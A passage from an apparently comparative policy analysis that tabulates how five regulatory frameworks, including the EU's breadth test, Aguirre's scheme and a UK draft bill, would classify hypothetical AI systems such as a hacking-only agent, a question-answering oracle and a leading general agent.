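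| Small chatbot, just over 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | General-purpose, with light duties | Needs approval and monitoring | Tool | Outside | Probably outside |
| Specialised protein designer | Outside | Depends on compute and on the exceptions | Tool | Precursor if it can develop weapons without a person | Banned if it helps design weapons |
| Agent that can only hack | Probably outside | Depends on compute | Tool, under careful management | Precursor, or superintelligence if strong enough | Banned |
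| Brilliant oracle that only answers questions | General-purpose, probably with heavier duties | New training banned above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Tool, under careful management | Depends on the skills it could use without a person | Banned if it exceeds people in most domains |
| Leading general agent of late 2026 | General-purpose, with heavier duties | Existing model stays, new training banned | Close to the forbidden zone or in it | Precursor skills, possibly superintelligence | Probably banned |

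All five texts apply to the leading agents in some way, and they disagree most about the hacking agent and the oracle. Under the EU's breadth test, the hacking agent is less of a concern than the oracle because the agent is narrow. Aguirre's scheme ranks them equally because each is strong in two of the three traits. The UK draft bill would control the hacking agent more strictly than the oracle, unless the oracle also had dangerous skills. Someone who fears an attack on a power grid has reason to prefer the UK's order, while someone who fears that machines will take over most intellectual work has more reason to watch the oracle.
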